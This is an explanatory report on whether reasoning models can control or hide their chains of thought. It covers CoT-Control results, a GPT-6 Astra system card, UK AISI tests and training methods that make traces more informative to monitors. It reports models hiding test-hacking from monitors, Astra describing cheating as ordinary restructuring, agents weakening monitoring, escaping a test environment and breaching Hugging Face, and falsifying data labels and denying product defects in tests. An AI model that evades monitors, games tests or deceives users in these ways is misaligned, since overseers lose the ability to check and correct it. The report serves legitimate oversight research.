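OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, introduced a test called CoT-Control. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought. The model may have to reason only in lowercase letters, avoid a word that the problem almost requires, or add a given word to every sentence. A model's controllability score is the share of its reasoning traces that follow the instruction.

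The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that scores in the research paper ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's post gives a maximum of 15.4%, but only for "current" frontier models, which presumably excludes the older Claude model. Most models scored below 10%. The same models followed instructions about their answers, rather than their chains of thought, 37.8% to 69.3% of the time.

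The models often seemed to understand the instructions. Told to avoid the word "XOR", GPT-5.2 used it several times, wrote in its trace that it had done so, and then used it four more times. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores by up to four percentage points.

Larger open-weight models scored somewhat higher on controllability than smaller ones. Scores fell when models reasoned for longer and during reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's controllability fell more than tenfold as it learned to solve mathematics problems. OpenAI found the low scores encouraging, because a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning may not be able to keep a plan out of it either. But the company did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

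### What changed with Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares controllability across traces of similar length, because longer traces are harder to control and a model that writes little would otherwise have an advantage. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the baseline OpenAI uses throughout, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Controllability was therefore already rising before Astra. Astra's advantage held for all three question sets and all eight instruction types that OpenAI reports.

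UK AISI ran its own tests before the release, and OpenAI published the results in the same document.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about its trace (OpenAI, 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows instructions about its trace (UK AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of mathematics problem solved without a trace (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

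In one of OpenAI's examples, the models had to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem. GPT-5.5 spent much of its trace discussing whether to obey and then didn't. Astra wrote out its whole calculation in alternating letters. In another example, Astra had to identify the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about something else. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer.

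CoT-Control counts both examples as successful control, but they show different abilities. The physics trace contains the working in the required form. The trace about the desk contains nothing relevant, so Astra must have worked out the answer in its activations.

On the evaluations that Guan and colleagues developed, a monitor given only the chain of thought scored lower for Astra than for Sol at most trace lengths, though the gap narrowed for longer traces. A monitor given everything also scored lower for Astra at most lengths, but one given only actions and answers scored higher.

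Most of the decline came from short traces that omitted or weakened the evidence, and Astra also left its trace empty or nearly empty more often. On several tests, the gap largely closed when both models wrote at length. But Astra writes much less than Sol at the same effort setting, and at medium effort it scored lower on almost every test. Comparing traces of equal length better shows whether Astra reasons less openly, but the comparison at equal settings matters more for monitoring because it uses the traces Astra writes in practice.

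On two tests, the gap remained even for long traces. In one set of health questions that tests the influence of a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces seemed independent of it. Earlier models gave the same kind of justification when tested with planted hints. However, Astra cited the opinion in its final answers to the health questions more often than Sol did, which is the reverse of the usual pattern with planted hints.

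Wording was also a factor. When a coding task was impossible without cheating, Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a constraint, whereas Astra often described the same workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code. OpenAI says this isn't necessarily deliberate but is consistent with more motivated reasoning. UK AISI could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases.

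Customers see only summaries of Astra's reasoning, and UK AISI found that these were sometimes missing. On long simulated cybersecurity tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning had no summary. An outside organization monitoring Astra through these summaries would often have none to check.

### Solving problems without writing

UK AISI measured no-CoT capability by giving Astra mathematics competition problems and requiring an answer without written reasoning. It reported the result as a time horizon, which is how long people take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes and Sol's was 3.6.

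*Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Gould and colleagues that found such horizons roughly doubling every year. At that rate, a rise from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes would take about three years, but it happened between one OpenAI flagship model and the next. UK AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its horizon because a model can repeat a remembered answer without working it out. OpenAI's tests also showed large gains without reasoning, including on tasks where the model must answer immediately with a number, so remembered answers probably don't explain all of the increase.

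In the five-cup game, a model that can track 20 swaps in its activations writes no reasoning for a monitor to read unless the list has more than 20 swaps. OpenAI says it has no plans to offer Astra with reasoning turned off, but Astra could still leave its reasoning trace empty.

A half-hour mathematics problem is quite different from half an hour of work as an agent. An agent has to open files and run commands to get the information it needs. Greater no-CoT capability lets it decide what to do without writing out its reasoning, but these actions still leave a record.

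UK AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors in practice and made no claim about its overall monitorability. It also ran out of time to test Astra's monitorability as an agent. The institute had predicted in its May report, *Loss of Oversight*, the kind of weakening that Taylor and colleagues reported across frontier models in December.

### Where the changes came from

In September, OpenAI was still investigating why Astra had gained more control over its reasoning. It had found that this control increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with its earlier models, and that Astra's capability without a chain of thought rose with it. OpenAI was fairly confident that no significant grading of the chain of thought was involved. This claim is somewhat more credible because OpenAI now scans its training runs for graders that see the reasoning by accident.

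That statement may not cover limits on length, however. In its December 2025 post, OpenAI discussed limits on reasoning length separately from direct pressure on the chain of thought, although a length penalty is direct pressure as this report uses the term. If Astra was trained with such a limit, that could have contributed to its short traces.

OpenAI followed up in November with a study of its models from GPT-5 to Astra. The study attributes the rise in no-CoT capability to better pretraining and some architectural changes, and finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can raise controllability. Inc. Russia, a business publication, reports that the researchers also link the decline in transparency to efforts to save compute.

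The November finding about architecture concerns no-CoT capability, so it does not directly contradict the system card, where OpenAI was "quite confident" that architectural changes did not explain the rise in controllability. But if controllability rises with no-CoT capability because a model that needs its trace less can control it more easily, an architectural change that raises no-CoT capability would also raise controllability indirectly.

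Around the time of the release, The Information reported that Astra uses a looped design, citing a person with knowledge of its development. A looped model passes the same text through some of its layers several times before it writes the next token, which would let it take more steps in a row without writing anything. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of computation in its frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That figure is consistent with a small amount of looping but not with long hidden reasoning, and it does not describe or confirm the design. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* points out that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers had coauthored the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but fragile.

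The role of reinforcement learning is harder to explain, since controllability fell during the OLMo model's training but rose during Astra's. The OLMo result comes from one small model trained only on mathematics. A reward for correct answers gives such a model no reason to keep following unusual instructions about its reasoning. Its traces may also have grown longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, and longer traces are harder to control. Astra is far larger, and OpenAI probably trained it on a much wider range of tasks, many of them with detailed instructions. A habit of following instructions when writing answers could then spread to the reasoning, as in the spillover described earlier.

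A model could also score higher because it needs its trace less. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model complies with 80% of instructions when it could solve the problem without the trace, and 10% when it couldn't. Its overall compliance would be 17% if it could solve a tenth of the problems without the trace, and 59% if it could solve seven tenths, even though it had become no better at controlling reasoning that it needs. These totals resemble the scores for Sol and Astra, but many other combinations of figures would give similar totals.

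A developer could check this by scoring controllability only on problems the model cannot solve without a chain of thought. If Astra still did much better than Sol, it would have gained control over reasoning it depends on. That would be more worrying than the ability to describe a sunny desk in its chain of thought while answering a trivia question.

The experiment by Yong and colleagues supports the finding about model-generated data. They had GPT-5.5 rewrite gpt-oss-20b's reasoning traces from 15,000 correctly solved mathematics problems, each in the voice of a different persona. They then trained gpt-oss-20b on the rewritten traces, naming the persona in the prompt. The model became much better at following CoT-Control's instructions, which have nothing to do with personas. It had apparently learned to let a prompt determine how it reasons. A developer who starts training a new model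 on traces that another model wrote or rewrote might produce the same effect unintentionally.

These explanations are compatible. Reinforcement learning may lower controllability in one run and raise it in another, depending on the tasks, the starting model and the length of the traces. Nobody has published a comparison that varies these factors one at a time in a frontier model, so it is too early to say that reinforcement learning has a typical effect on controllability.

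### Ability and inclination

Controllability and no-CoT capability are proxies. Neither measures how often a model hides misbehavior, and a model that can hide something may have no tendency to do so.

Yong and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence that greater control can reduce monitorability even when the model has no reason to hide anything. The model had to complete an extra task that the monitor didn't know about, but it wasn't told to conceal the task. Training on the personas lowered the average g-mean² from 0.94 to 0.68, although the training data contained no examples of evading a monitor. Shorter traces don't explain the whole drop, because it also appeared among traces of similar length.

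The drop was smaller when the model had to reason in writing. The trained model scored 0.07 lower than the original on extra physics questions that required a trace, and 0.16 lower on questions it could answer without one. Besides changing controllability, the training may have taught the model to treat its chain of thought as a performance in a given voice. Yong and colleagues did not identify which change made the traces less informative.

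Comparisons between existing models are less clear. Haskins and colleagues found that more controllable models became harder to monitor after learning about monitors from documents. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reports that this relationship depends on the type of instruction. Models that were better at starting sentences in a prescribed way were harder to monitor, but skill at switching between uppercase and lowercase letters was not predictive. Astra's ability to alternate letter case may therefore be weak evidence of how well it could conceal a plan. The same paper describes the general link between controllability and monitorability as an open question.

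When OpenAI told its models to evade monitors, Astra succeeded more often than Sol, mainly against monitors that could read only the chain of thought. However, Inc. Russia reports that more controllable models did no better in some of the November study's tests.

There is less evidence about whether Astra is inclined to avoid oversight. In one OpenAI evaluation, it shortened its traces after learning that a monitor would read them, though nobody had asked it to hide anything. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two cases in which OpenAI's agents, one of them based on Astra, weakened monitoring during ordinary engineering work. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for this behavior. These cases make it harder to treat Astra's abilities as purely hypothetical, but they don't show how common such behavior is or whether the model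 has a stable aim of avoiding oversight.

### A better-behaved model that is harder to check

OpenAI released Astra despite these results because it also found the model better aligned than Sol. Its largest comparison used 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. For each task, OpenAI removed the last turn of the conversation and had each model write a new one, while another model simulated the results of the models' commands. A monitor then looked for misbehavior and rated its severity.

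Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, compared with 73 for Sol. OpenAI defines serious misbehavior as something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Less serious flags fell from 19.46% of tasks for Sol to 13.62% for Astra, though Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), models may be getting safer but also harder to monitor.

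A monitor produced these flags, and if Astra reveals less, the monitor may have missed more of what it did. This would explain the whole difference in serious flags only if the monitor detected Astra's misbehavior less than half as often as Sol's. That seems unlikely for actions such as deleting data or switching off a monitoring system, which are visible without the chain of thought. A detection rate about 30% lower would explain the difference in less serious flags. Some of these concern deception and concealed uncertainty, where a monitor depends more on what the model writes, so the improvement in less serious flags is less certain.

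Astra also wrote that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model had written this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But a model that writes down less of its reasoning can suspect a test without mentioning it, and OpenAI's filter would not remove those cases.

Outside tests gave mixed results. Apollo Research gave the models a simulated research task in which they could falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. Apollo said that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the testing period was short and the model often wrote that it was being tested. In UK AISI's simulated cybersecurity tasks, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not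 specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post about the system card, accepts OpenAI's finding that monitorability fell but argues that several of OpenAI's reassuring claims are unjustified, including the claim that Astra can't carry out hidden reasoning in innocent-looking text. The post also argues that some of the improved behavior OpenAI treats as good news could be a warning sign. A model that is good at recognizing tests and controlling its reasoning would produce favorable results whether or not it was well aligned.

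The objection is strongest where OpenAI's evidence comes from reading traces. It doesn't show that Astra is misaligned, and if every favorable result could equally be a sign of concealment, no behavioral test could count in a model's favor. The outcomes of individual actions, such as whether Astra falsified a label, are better evidence because they don't depend on what it writes in its trace.

OpenAI also suggests that the danger may be largely limited to misbehavior that requires no chain of thought. This is true only if the incriminating part of the task is the part the model needs to write down. As in the medical example from Bürger and colleagues, an agent could use its chain of thought for the difficult but harmless parts of a task and decide on the harmful part in its activations.

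OpenAI told its critics that it relies mainly on the model being aligned and uses monitoring as a further layer of protection. Its production monitor reads the model's actions as well as its reasoning, and OpenAI expects the most destructive behavior to be obvious from the actions alone. It concedes that reading the actions doesn't help with deliberate underperformance, because it is hard to tell from a poor result whether the model was trying. On September 9, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable.

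OpenAI has also begun to rely less on the written reasoning. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system that first looks for patterns in the model's activations. Other models then review the reasoning and tool use, and can refer cases to people. OpenAI tested the system on the record of the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's own agents had broken out of a test environment. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is a useful test of the whole system, but OpenAI already knew what had happened, and the test doesn't show how well the system would detect a model that wrote less about its plans.

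OpenAI is also investigating whether it can reverse the rise in controllability in future training runs. In the system card, it promises not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment generalizes, but it doesn't specify the limit there.

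## Training the reasoning to reveal what the model does

In most of the cases so far, training made traces less useful to a reader without anyone intending it. Usman Anwar, Tim Bakker and their coauthors have tried to make traces more useful by rewarding a model when its trace makes its output easier to predict. They introduced this reward in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (February 2026, revised October 2026) and used it to keep traces informative during reinforcement learning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026), Anwar and colleagues used it to repair traces that earlier training had degraded.

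### How much a trace tells a reader

The reward is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose an agent cheats on half of its tasks. Someone who has read nothing can only guess, as with a coin toss, and this amount of uncertainty is one bit. A trace that always settles the question carries one bit of information about cheating. If the trace lets a reader call it correctly 90% of the time, with errors equally likely both ways, the remaining uncertainty is

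$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

so the trace carries about 0.53 bits. Being wrong one time in ten costs the reader almost half of the information.

The February paper proves that this quantity limits how much a trace can help a monitor. If a trace carries no information about cheating beyond what the prompt already gives, even a perfect monitor gains nothing by reading it. The limit is loose. In the example, reading the trace raises accuracy by 40 percentage points, but the formula allows up to 86.

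A real monitor may also misread the trace and expect the wrong output, or predict the output correctly but fail to recognize it as cheating. The researchers expect the second error to be more common with current models, which are not very good at encoded reasoning.

### Rewarding information about the whole output

A developer could reward a model whenever a monitor that reads its trace correctly classifies whether the model cheated. The February paper tests this method for comparison. The method requires someone to know in which attempts the model cheated, and it covers only the kinds of misbehavior that the developer thought to label.

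The main proposal is to reward information about the whole output, which needs no labels. Let X be the prompt, Z the trace, O the output, and Y any property that depends only on the prompt and the output, such as whether the code cheats. Then

$$I(Z;O\mid X) = I(Z;Y\mid X) + I(Z;O\mid X,Y)$$

The left side is the information the trace carries about the output, given the prompt. It splits into information about the property and information about the rest of the output. Neither part can be negative, so a trace can't carry more information about cheating than about the output as a whole.

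A trace can become more informative about an agent's code without revealing whether the code cheats. Suppose the code either cheats or doesn't, and comes in one of four layouts, with all eight combinations equally likely. A trace that fully describes the code carries three bits of information about it. A trace that discusses only the layout carries two bits, none of them about cheating. Training that raises the information from one bit to two might therefore not help a monitor detect cheating. The researchers prove that no property becomes harder to predict if training only adds text to a trace, but they acknowledge that real training may not work this way.

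To calculate the reward, the researchers have the model attempt the same prompt n times. They then check how probable each output is after its own trace, compared with its average probability after all n traces:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right]$$

Here |o_i| is the length of the output. Suppose there are four attempts, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the reward before dividing by length is log₂(0.8/0.35), or about 1.2 bits. If the output had a probability of 0.8 after every trace, the reward would be zero, because the trace would make no difference.

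The model being trained supplies all the probabilities in this calculation, and no monitor is involved. The reward therefore measures how well the model can predict its own output from the trace.

### Using the reward while a model learns to cheat

The February paper tests the reward on three tasks with flaws that a model could exploit. In a coding task, the model saw two of the three tests, and only those two counted toward its reward. In a mathematics task, the grader accepted any negative number as correct, and the prompt hinted at this. In the third task, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language, and its reward depended only on whether the result compiled. The models had about 7 billion parameters.

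Adding a reward for traces that a monitor did not flag had the same effect that Baker and colleagues found. By the end of training, the monitor was right only 28% of the time in coding, 6% in mathematics and 1% in translation. The researchers then added the information reward to the other two.

| Task | Hacking, task reward only | Hacking, with monitor reward | Hacking, with both monitor and information rewards | Monitor's accuracy in the last case |
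|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 96% | 72% | 12% | 89% |
| Mathematics | 99% | 97% | 1% | 94% |
| Translation into Lean | 85% | 98% | 26% | 51% |

The large fall in hacking makes sense given how the rewards combine. If the model openly plans a hack, it loses the monitor reward. If it writes an honest derivation and then answers with an unrelated negative number, it loses the information reward, because the derivation doesn't predict that number. It can earn all three rewards by doing the task honestly and showing that work in its trace.

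The monitor was about as accurate in coding as one that never raised an alarm, and less accurate in mathematics and translation. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in every attempt without a hack, which is 88% of attempts in coding, 99% in mathematics and 74% in translation. These figures therefore show that the models hacked less, but not that a monitor could spot the remaining hacks. There is better evidence that the traces improved. A language model rated, from 0 to 4, how much of the reasoning needed for the answer each trace contained. The average was 2.6 in coding and 2.5 in translation, compared with 1.7 and 1.0 after training on the task and monitor rewards. In mathematics, the average hardly differed.

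The information reward also needs careful tuning. When the researchers made it too strong for a 3-billion-parameter model, the model wrote very simple traces followed by degenerate outputs. In the mathematics task, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 19% of problems correctly, compared with 24% for a model trained on a reward without the flaw. The researchers could compare settings because they had hidden tests or another independent check on each task. A developer without one could still calculate the reward, since it requires no labels, but would have trouble knowing how strong to make it.

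### Repairing degraded traces

In the October paper, Anwar and colleagues use the information reward in a separate stage after other training, without a task reward or a monitor. They give the top quarter of traces in each group the same reward, so that improving traces that are already good does not raise the reward and training concentrates on the less informative ones.

They also limit how far the model can change what it does after a given trace. Without such a limit, a model could make its traces more informative by giving ordinary words private meanings. Suppose that the original model deletes a test 90% of the time after writing that it will, and that training reduces this to 10%. The researchers' measure of change, the χ² divergence, would be

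$$\frac{(0.1-0.9)^2}{0.9} + \frac{(0.9-0.1)^2}{0.1} \approx 7.1$$

In two of the experiments, the average change allowed was 0.4. The model can still write different traces, which can change its behavior a great deal.

**Compression.** The first degraded model was gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers had trained to answer science questions correctly with less text. A language model gave each trace a single rating from 0 to 4 for completeness and how easily a person could follow it. On the GPQA Diamond questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 over 200 training steps. Training with the information reward then raised it to 3.66, recovering 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

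According to the paper's abstract, the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability in the three models, but these results are weaker. The researchers also published ratings for the model after 100 steps of compression, so readers can work out what a developer would have gained by stopping there.

| Questions | Loss recovered by the information reward | Length saving kept | Loss avoided by stopping at 100 steps | Length saving kept |
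|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 56% | 80% | 44% | 83% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42% | 82% | 44% | 85% |
| AIME | 24% | 73% | 44% | 76% |

The information reward did better than stopping early on the kind of questions used in training, about the same on the general-knowledge questions of MMLU-Pro, and worse on AIME mathematics. Much of the recovery may therefore come from making the traces longer again.

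**Training against a monitor.** The second model was the Qwen2.5-7B model mentioned earlier, which had learned to hack the coding task and hide this from a monitor. The table shows the effect of the information reward with and without the limit on change.

| | Degraded model | Information reward, no limit | Information reward with limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that hack | 86% | 11% | 27% |
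| Attempts that solve the task | 11% | 21% | 49% |
| Hacks the monitor catches | 1.4% | 55% | 37% |
| False alarms on other attempts | 2.9% | 20% | 3.9% |

With the limit, undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%, mostly because the model hacked less. The monitor caught only 37% of the hacks that remained. In the February paper, a model that had learned the same coding task without a monitor in its reward hacked 96% of the time. The monitor was 92% accurate there, so it caught at least nine in ten of those hacks. The limit therefore only partly restored the monitor's ability to detect hacks.

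To test where the improvement came from, the researchers gave the repaired model's traces to the degraded model and had it write the code. It solved 48% of the tasks, as many as the repaired model, compared with 12% when it used its own traces. The degraded model could therefore already write correct code when given a suitable trace, and the training mainly made it write such traces.

**Synthetic documents.** The third model was the researchers' copy of the gpt-oss-120b model that Haskins and colleagues had trained on documents about a monitor. When a product had a defect, the model denied it in 55.6% of responses before training with the information reward and the limit, and in 24.5% afterward. A monitor caught 39.5% of the denials before this training and 93.1% afterward, so undetected deception fell from about a third of these responses to less than 2%. The rate of denial varied considerably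 between runs, but the monitor's improvement was consistent.

This is the clearest success of the three, perhaps because the model is supposed to answer only yes or no when the customer asks whether a defect is known. When there is a defect, knowing the answer is almost the same as knowing whether the model is deceiving the customer. With code, a trace could describe far more of the output without mentioning a hack.

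The coding experiment also used labels. The researchers chose the limit of 0.4 by comparing how often the monitor caught hacks with how often it raised false alarms during training, which required them to know which attempts were hacks.

### Models that training had not degraded

Anwar and colleagues also applied the method to models whose traces had not been deliberately damaged. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on three sets of harmful requests, then had monitors read the beginning of each trace and predict whether the response would be safe. Each monitor's score was the average of its accuracy on safe responses and its accuracy on unsafe ones, so the score doesn't rise just because unsafe responses become rarer. Scores rose by 3 to 11 percentage points for the two monitors that read the text. The better of the two reached 70% to 75%, depending on the set of requests.

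A probe that read the model's activations also improved, and it remained more accurate than either monitor. So some information about what the model would do was easier to get from its activations than from its traces, even after training had rewarded it for making those traces informative.

On science questions, the rating of the undamaged gpt-oss-120b model's traces rose only from 3.79 to 3.84, while the typical trace became 44% longer. The researchers also looked for passages that changed the probability of the model's final answer by more than ten percentage points. The share of traces with at least one such passage rose from 41.9% to 45.5%. Most traces still had no such passage, so the training did not turn most of them into reasoning that visibly decides the answer.

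*Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check also sometimes makes traces more monitorable early in training. The effect depends strongly on the training data, especially its diversity and whether it includes instruction-following tasks. A useful test would compare the information reward with ordinary training on diverse data that includes such tasks, since changing the data puts no direct pressure on the trace.

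### Announcing the output without the reasons

A model could earn the information reward by stating what it will do without explaining why. A trace that ends with "I will delete the third test" already carries nearly all the information about that action, so explaining the decision would add almost nothing to the reward. As the February paper notes, a justification written after the fact or a trace that contains excerpts from the output can also carry information about the output.

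Such an announcement is still useful to a monitor that has to act before the model does, or that can interpret a sentence more easily than a thousand lines of code. It is less useful to a monitor that can see the action and needs to determine whether the model was repairing a faulty test or avoiding a hard problem. The researchers define monitorability by properties of the output and say their analysis may not apply to properties of the model itself, such as its awareness of being tested.

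The researchers checked whether the traces copied the output. In the coding task, no trace contained the whole output. In mathematics, 76% did, but so did 84% of the traces from a model trained on a reward without the flaw, because people and models usually state an answer at the end of a derivation. In the Lean task, the share rose from 0% to 53%. The researchers think the model was drafting its translation in the trace, because it sometimes corrected the draft afterward. When they deleted all copied passages, the monitor's accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in every task. This is fairly good evidence that the monitor didn't rely on copying in the coding task. It is weak evidence for the Lean task, where the monitor was right only about half the time either way. Searching for exact copies would also miss a model that paraphrased its output in the trace.

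In a harder test, the researchers trained gpt-oss-120b on science questions and told it about the reward. When they told it that the grader favored reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of traces that stated the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%, and the estimated information rose by about a quarter. With a second prompt, which described the calculation and how to exploit it, the share was 26%. A judge found explicit attempts to exploit the grader in only about 1% of traces, and the researchers conclude that current models don't seem to game the reward. But the repetition suggests that a model told about the reward will adapt its traces to it, even without saying so.

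Repetition increases the reward only a little on questions the model would answer the same way after any trace, because the reward depends on how each trace compares with the others. It could increase the reward more on questions where the answer varies between attempts.

The October paper includes better evidence about the model's reasons, although Anwar and colleagues did not design it as a test of this. In the customer-support task, the monitor was told to flag a trace only if it showed both that the model knew about the defect and that it planned to deny it. A trace that contained only the answer "no" should not have met this standard, yet the monitor flagged 93% of the denials. The traces for those denials must usually have shown that the model knew about the defect, as well as giving the answer. The paper's ten sample traces from the repaired model can't confirm this, because in all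 ten the model tells the customer the truth.

A model can also earn the reward by encoding its reasoning. Because the same model supplies the probabilities, a code that only it can read works as well as plain English. In the February paper's five runs on simple equations, the run with the most heavily encoded traces had by far the highest information score, though it failed the task. The researchers suggest having a different model supply the probabilities, so that such a code would earn nothing, but they did not try it. The limit in the October paper should make new codes harder to learn, but none of the three degraded models relied on a code, so the experiments don't show whether the limit would remove or prevent one.

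### How this differs from penalizing bad thoughts

The information reward is direct pressure because it is calculated from the trace, so OpenAI's advice against such pressure appears to apply to it. Part of OpenAI's argument is that ordinary reinforcement learning teaches a model that its chain of thought is private and that it can think anything there without punishment. The information reward does not punish any particular thought either. A trace that openly plans to cheat can receive as much reward as one that plans honest work, so the reward gives the model no reason to hide the plan. Baker and colleagues' penalty did give the model a reason to hide its plan, because a hack received far more reward when the trace did not mention it.

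The October method also uses no monitor during training, so it can't teach a model to exploit a particular monitor's weaknesses. It could still teach the model to shape its reasoning to influence whoever reads it. Anwar and colleagues tested the compressed model for this with instructions from CoT-Control. After they adjusted for length, the model followed 6.1% of the instructions before the repair and 6.0% or 7.0% after it, depending on how much change they allowed. Before compression, it had followed 3.2%. The repair therefore didn't noticeably increase the model's control over its reasoning, but it didn't reverse the increase that came with compression.

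### Training a model to admit what influenced it

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) targeted the model's reasons more directly in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Before reinforcement learning, they trained models to admit in their traces when a cue in the prompt had influenced their answer. If a model chooses A because the prompt says a professor favors A, a trace that only gives the answer A could earn the information reward but would not count as an admission.

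This approach needs examples in which someone knows what influenced the answer. Such examples are easy to make with planted cues, but hard to make for influences that no one has thought of, which the information reward is meant to cover. Admissions learned before reinforcement learning may also disappear during it if the reward depends on a grader that penalizes them, whereas the information reward can act throughout training or repair the damage afterwards. A developer could use both, with the admissions supplying reasons that the information reward doesn't require.

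### What remains untested at frontier scale

The largest model in either paper is gpt-oss-120b, and the researchers trained only a small set of weights added to it. All the degraded traces came from damage they caused on purpose. Anwar and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the method helps with failures that arise naturally in stronger agents, whether its effects last through further training, and whether they hold up when a model is under pressure to evade a monitor. They also leave open whether more informative traces can stay short, which matters to developers who pay for every token.

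Long agent tasks would make the reward harder to calculate. With 16 attempts at each prompt, the method has to score each output after each of the 16 traces, 256 combinations in all. That is manageable for a short program or a one-word answer. But an agent that works for hours alternates between reasoning and acting, and each action depends on what earlier commands returned, so a trace swapped in from another attempt may make no sense. A developer could apply the reward to one action at a time, but the method might then miss plans that span many steps.

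A model that needs its trace less may settle on its answer before it writes anything. A trace that names the answer will then usually earn the information reward, whether or not it shows how the model reached it. A developer could test this by using the information reward to train a model that performs well without a chain of thought, deleting the stated answers from its traces, and checking whether a monitor can still predict what the model will do.

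## What the cases share and where they differ

This table sets the eight cases side by side.

| Case | What training rewarded or changed | Was the trace graded? | What the trace came to do | How researchers measured it | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cheating | Passing tests without alarming a monitor | Yes | Leave out the cheating | Monitor's recall on known cheating, compared with a baseline agent | An OpenAI agent below the frontier |
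| Replaced words | Correct answers without certain strings | Yes | Carry the same steps in other strings | Inserting symbols into the trace and checking the answers | 3 and 7 billion parameters |
| Drifting language | Correct answers | No | Mix languages and use words in odd senses | Language consistency and word counts | 7 billion parameters to frontier |
| Justified answers | Correct answers or a preferred behavior | No | Defend an answer while omitting or distorting what counted for or against it | Planted hints, probes, and a judge with and without the trace | 8 billion parameters to frontier |
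| Pressure on the answer | A flawed reward, or documents about a monitor | No | Leave out the misbehavior | Share of misbehavior caught, compared with control models | Open models such as gpt-oss-120b |
| Accidental grading | Ordinary rewards from graders that sometimes saw the trace | In a small share of episodes | Uncertain | Monitorability tests and one repeated training run | Frontier |
| GPT-6 Astra | Training that OpenAI has only partly described | Not significantly, according to OpenAI | Follow instructions about its form and reveal less | Comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol at similar trace lengths | Frontier |
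| Information reward | Traces that make the output predictable | Yes | Show more of what the output will be | Monitors and judges, before and after training | Up to 120 billion parameters |

Explaining these results requires considering what the grading of the trace favored and what else earned reward at the same time. Whether anyone graded the trace doesn't explain them, since monitors missed misbehavior in cases where nobody graded it, and the information reward made traces more useful even though every trace was graded.

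### Whether an honest trace can earn the whole reward

Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed such an explanation in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (2026), which the post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses. They divide the reward into a part that depends only on the output o and a part that depends only on the trace z:

$$R(z,o) = R_{\text{output}}(o) + R_{\text{trace}}(z)$$

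The two parts of the reward are in conflict if no trace that scores well can describe the reasoning the model needs for a high output reward. For example, a coding agent may have to cheat to pass the tests but lose reward for writing about cheating. The parts are orthogonal, meaning independent, if a trace can score well and still describe that reasoning. If a developer rewards an agent for writing only in capital letters, the agent can still write in capitals that it will hack the tests. The parts are aligned if writing a high-scoring trace makes the model reason in a way that improves its output, as when a developer rewards valid steps in a proof.

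Kaufmann and colleagues predict that training will reduce monitorability when the parts conflict, leave it unchanged when they are orthogonal, and improve it when they are aligned. They assume the model's traces are clear to begin with, and they are mainly concerned with reasoning the model actually carries out in the text.

The researchers tested the predictions on two tasks. In one, the monitor looked for reasoning about a backdoor, a hidden weakness that the model was putting into code. In the other, it looked for reasoning about a coin whose flips the model had to track. They paired each task with several rewards for the trace, and used both ordinary reinforcement learning and an in-context version, where the model learns from feedback in its prompt while its weights stay fixed.

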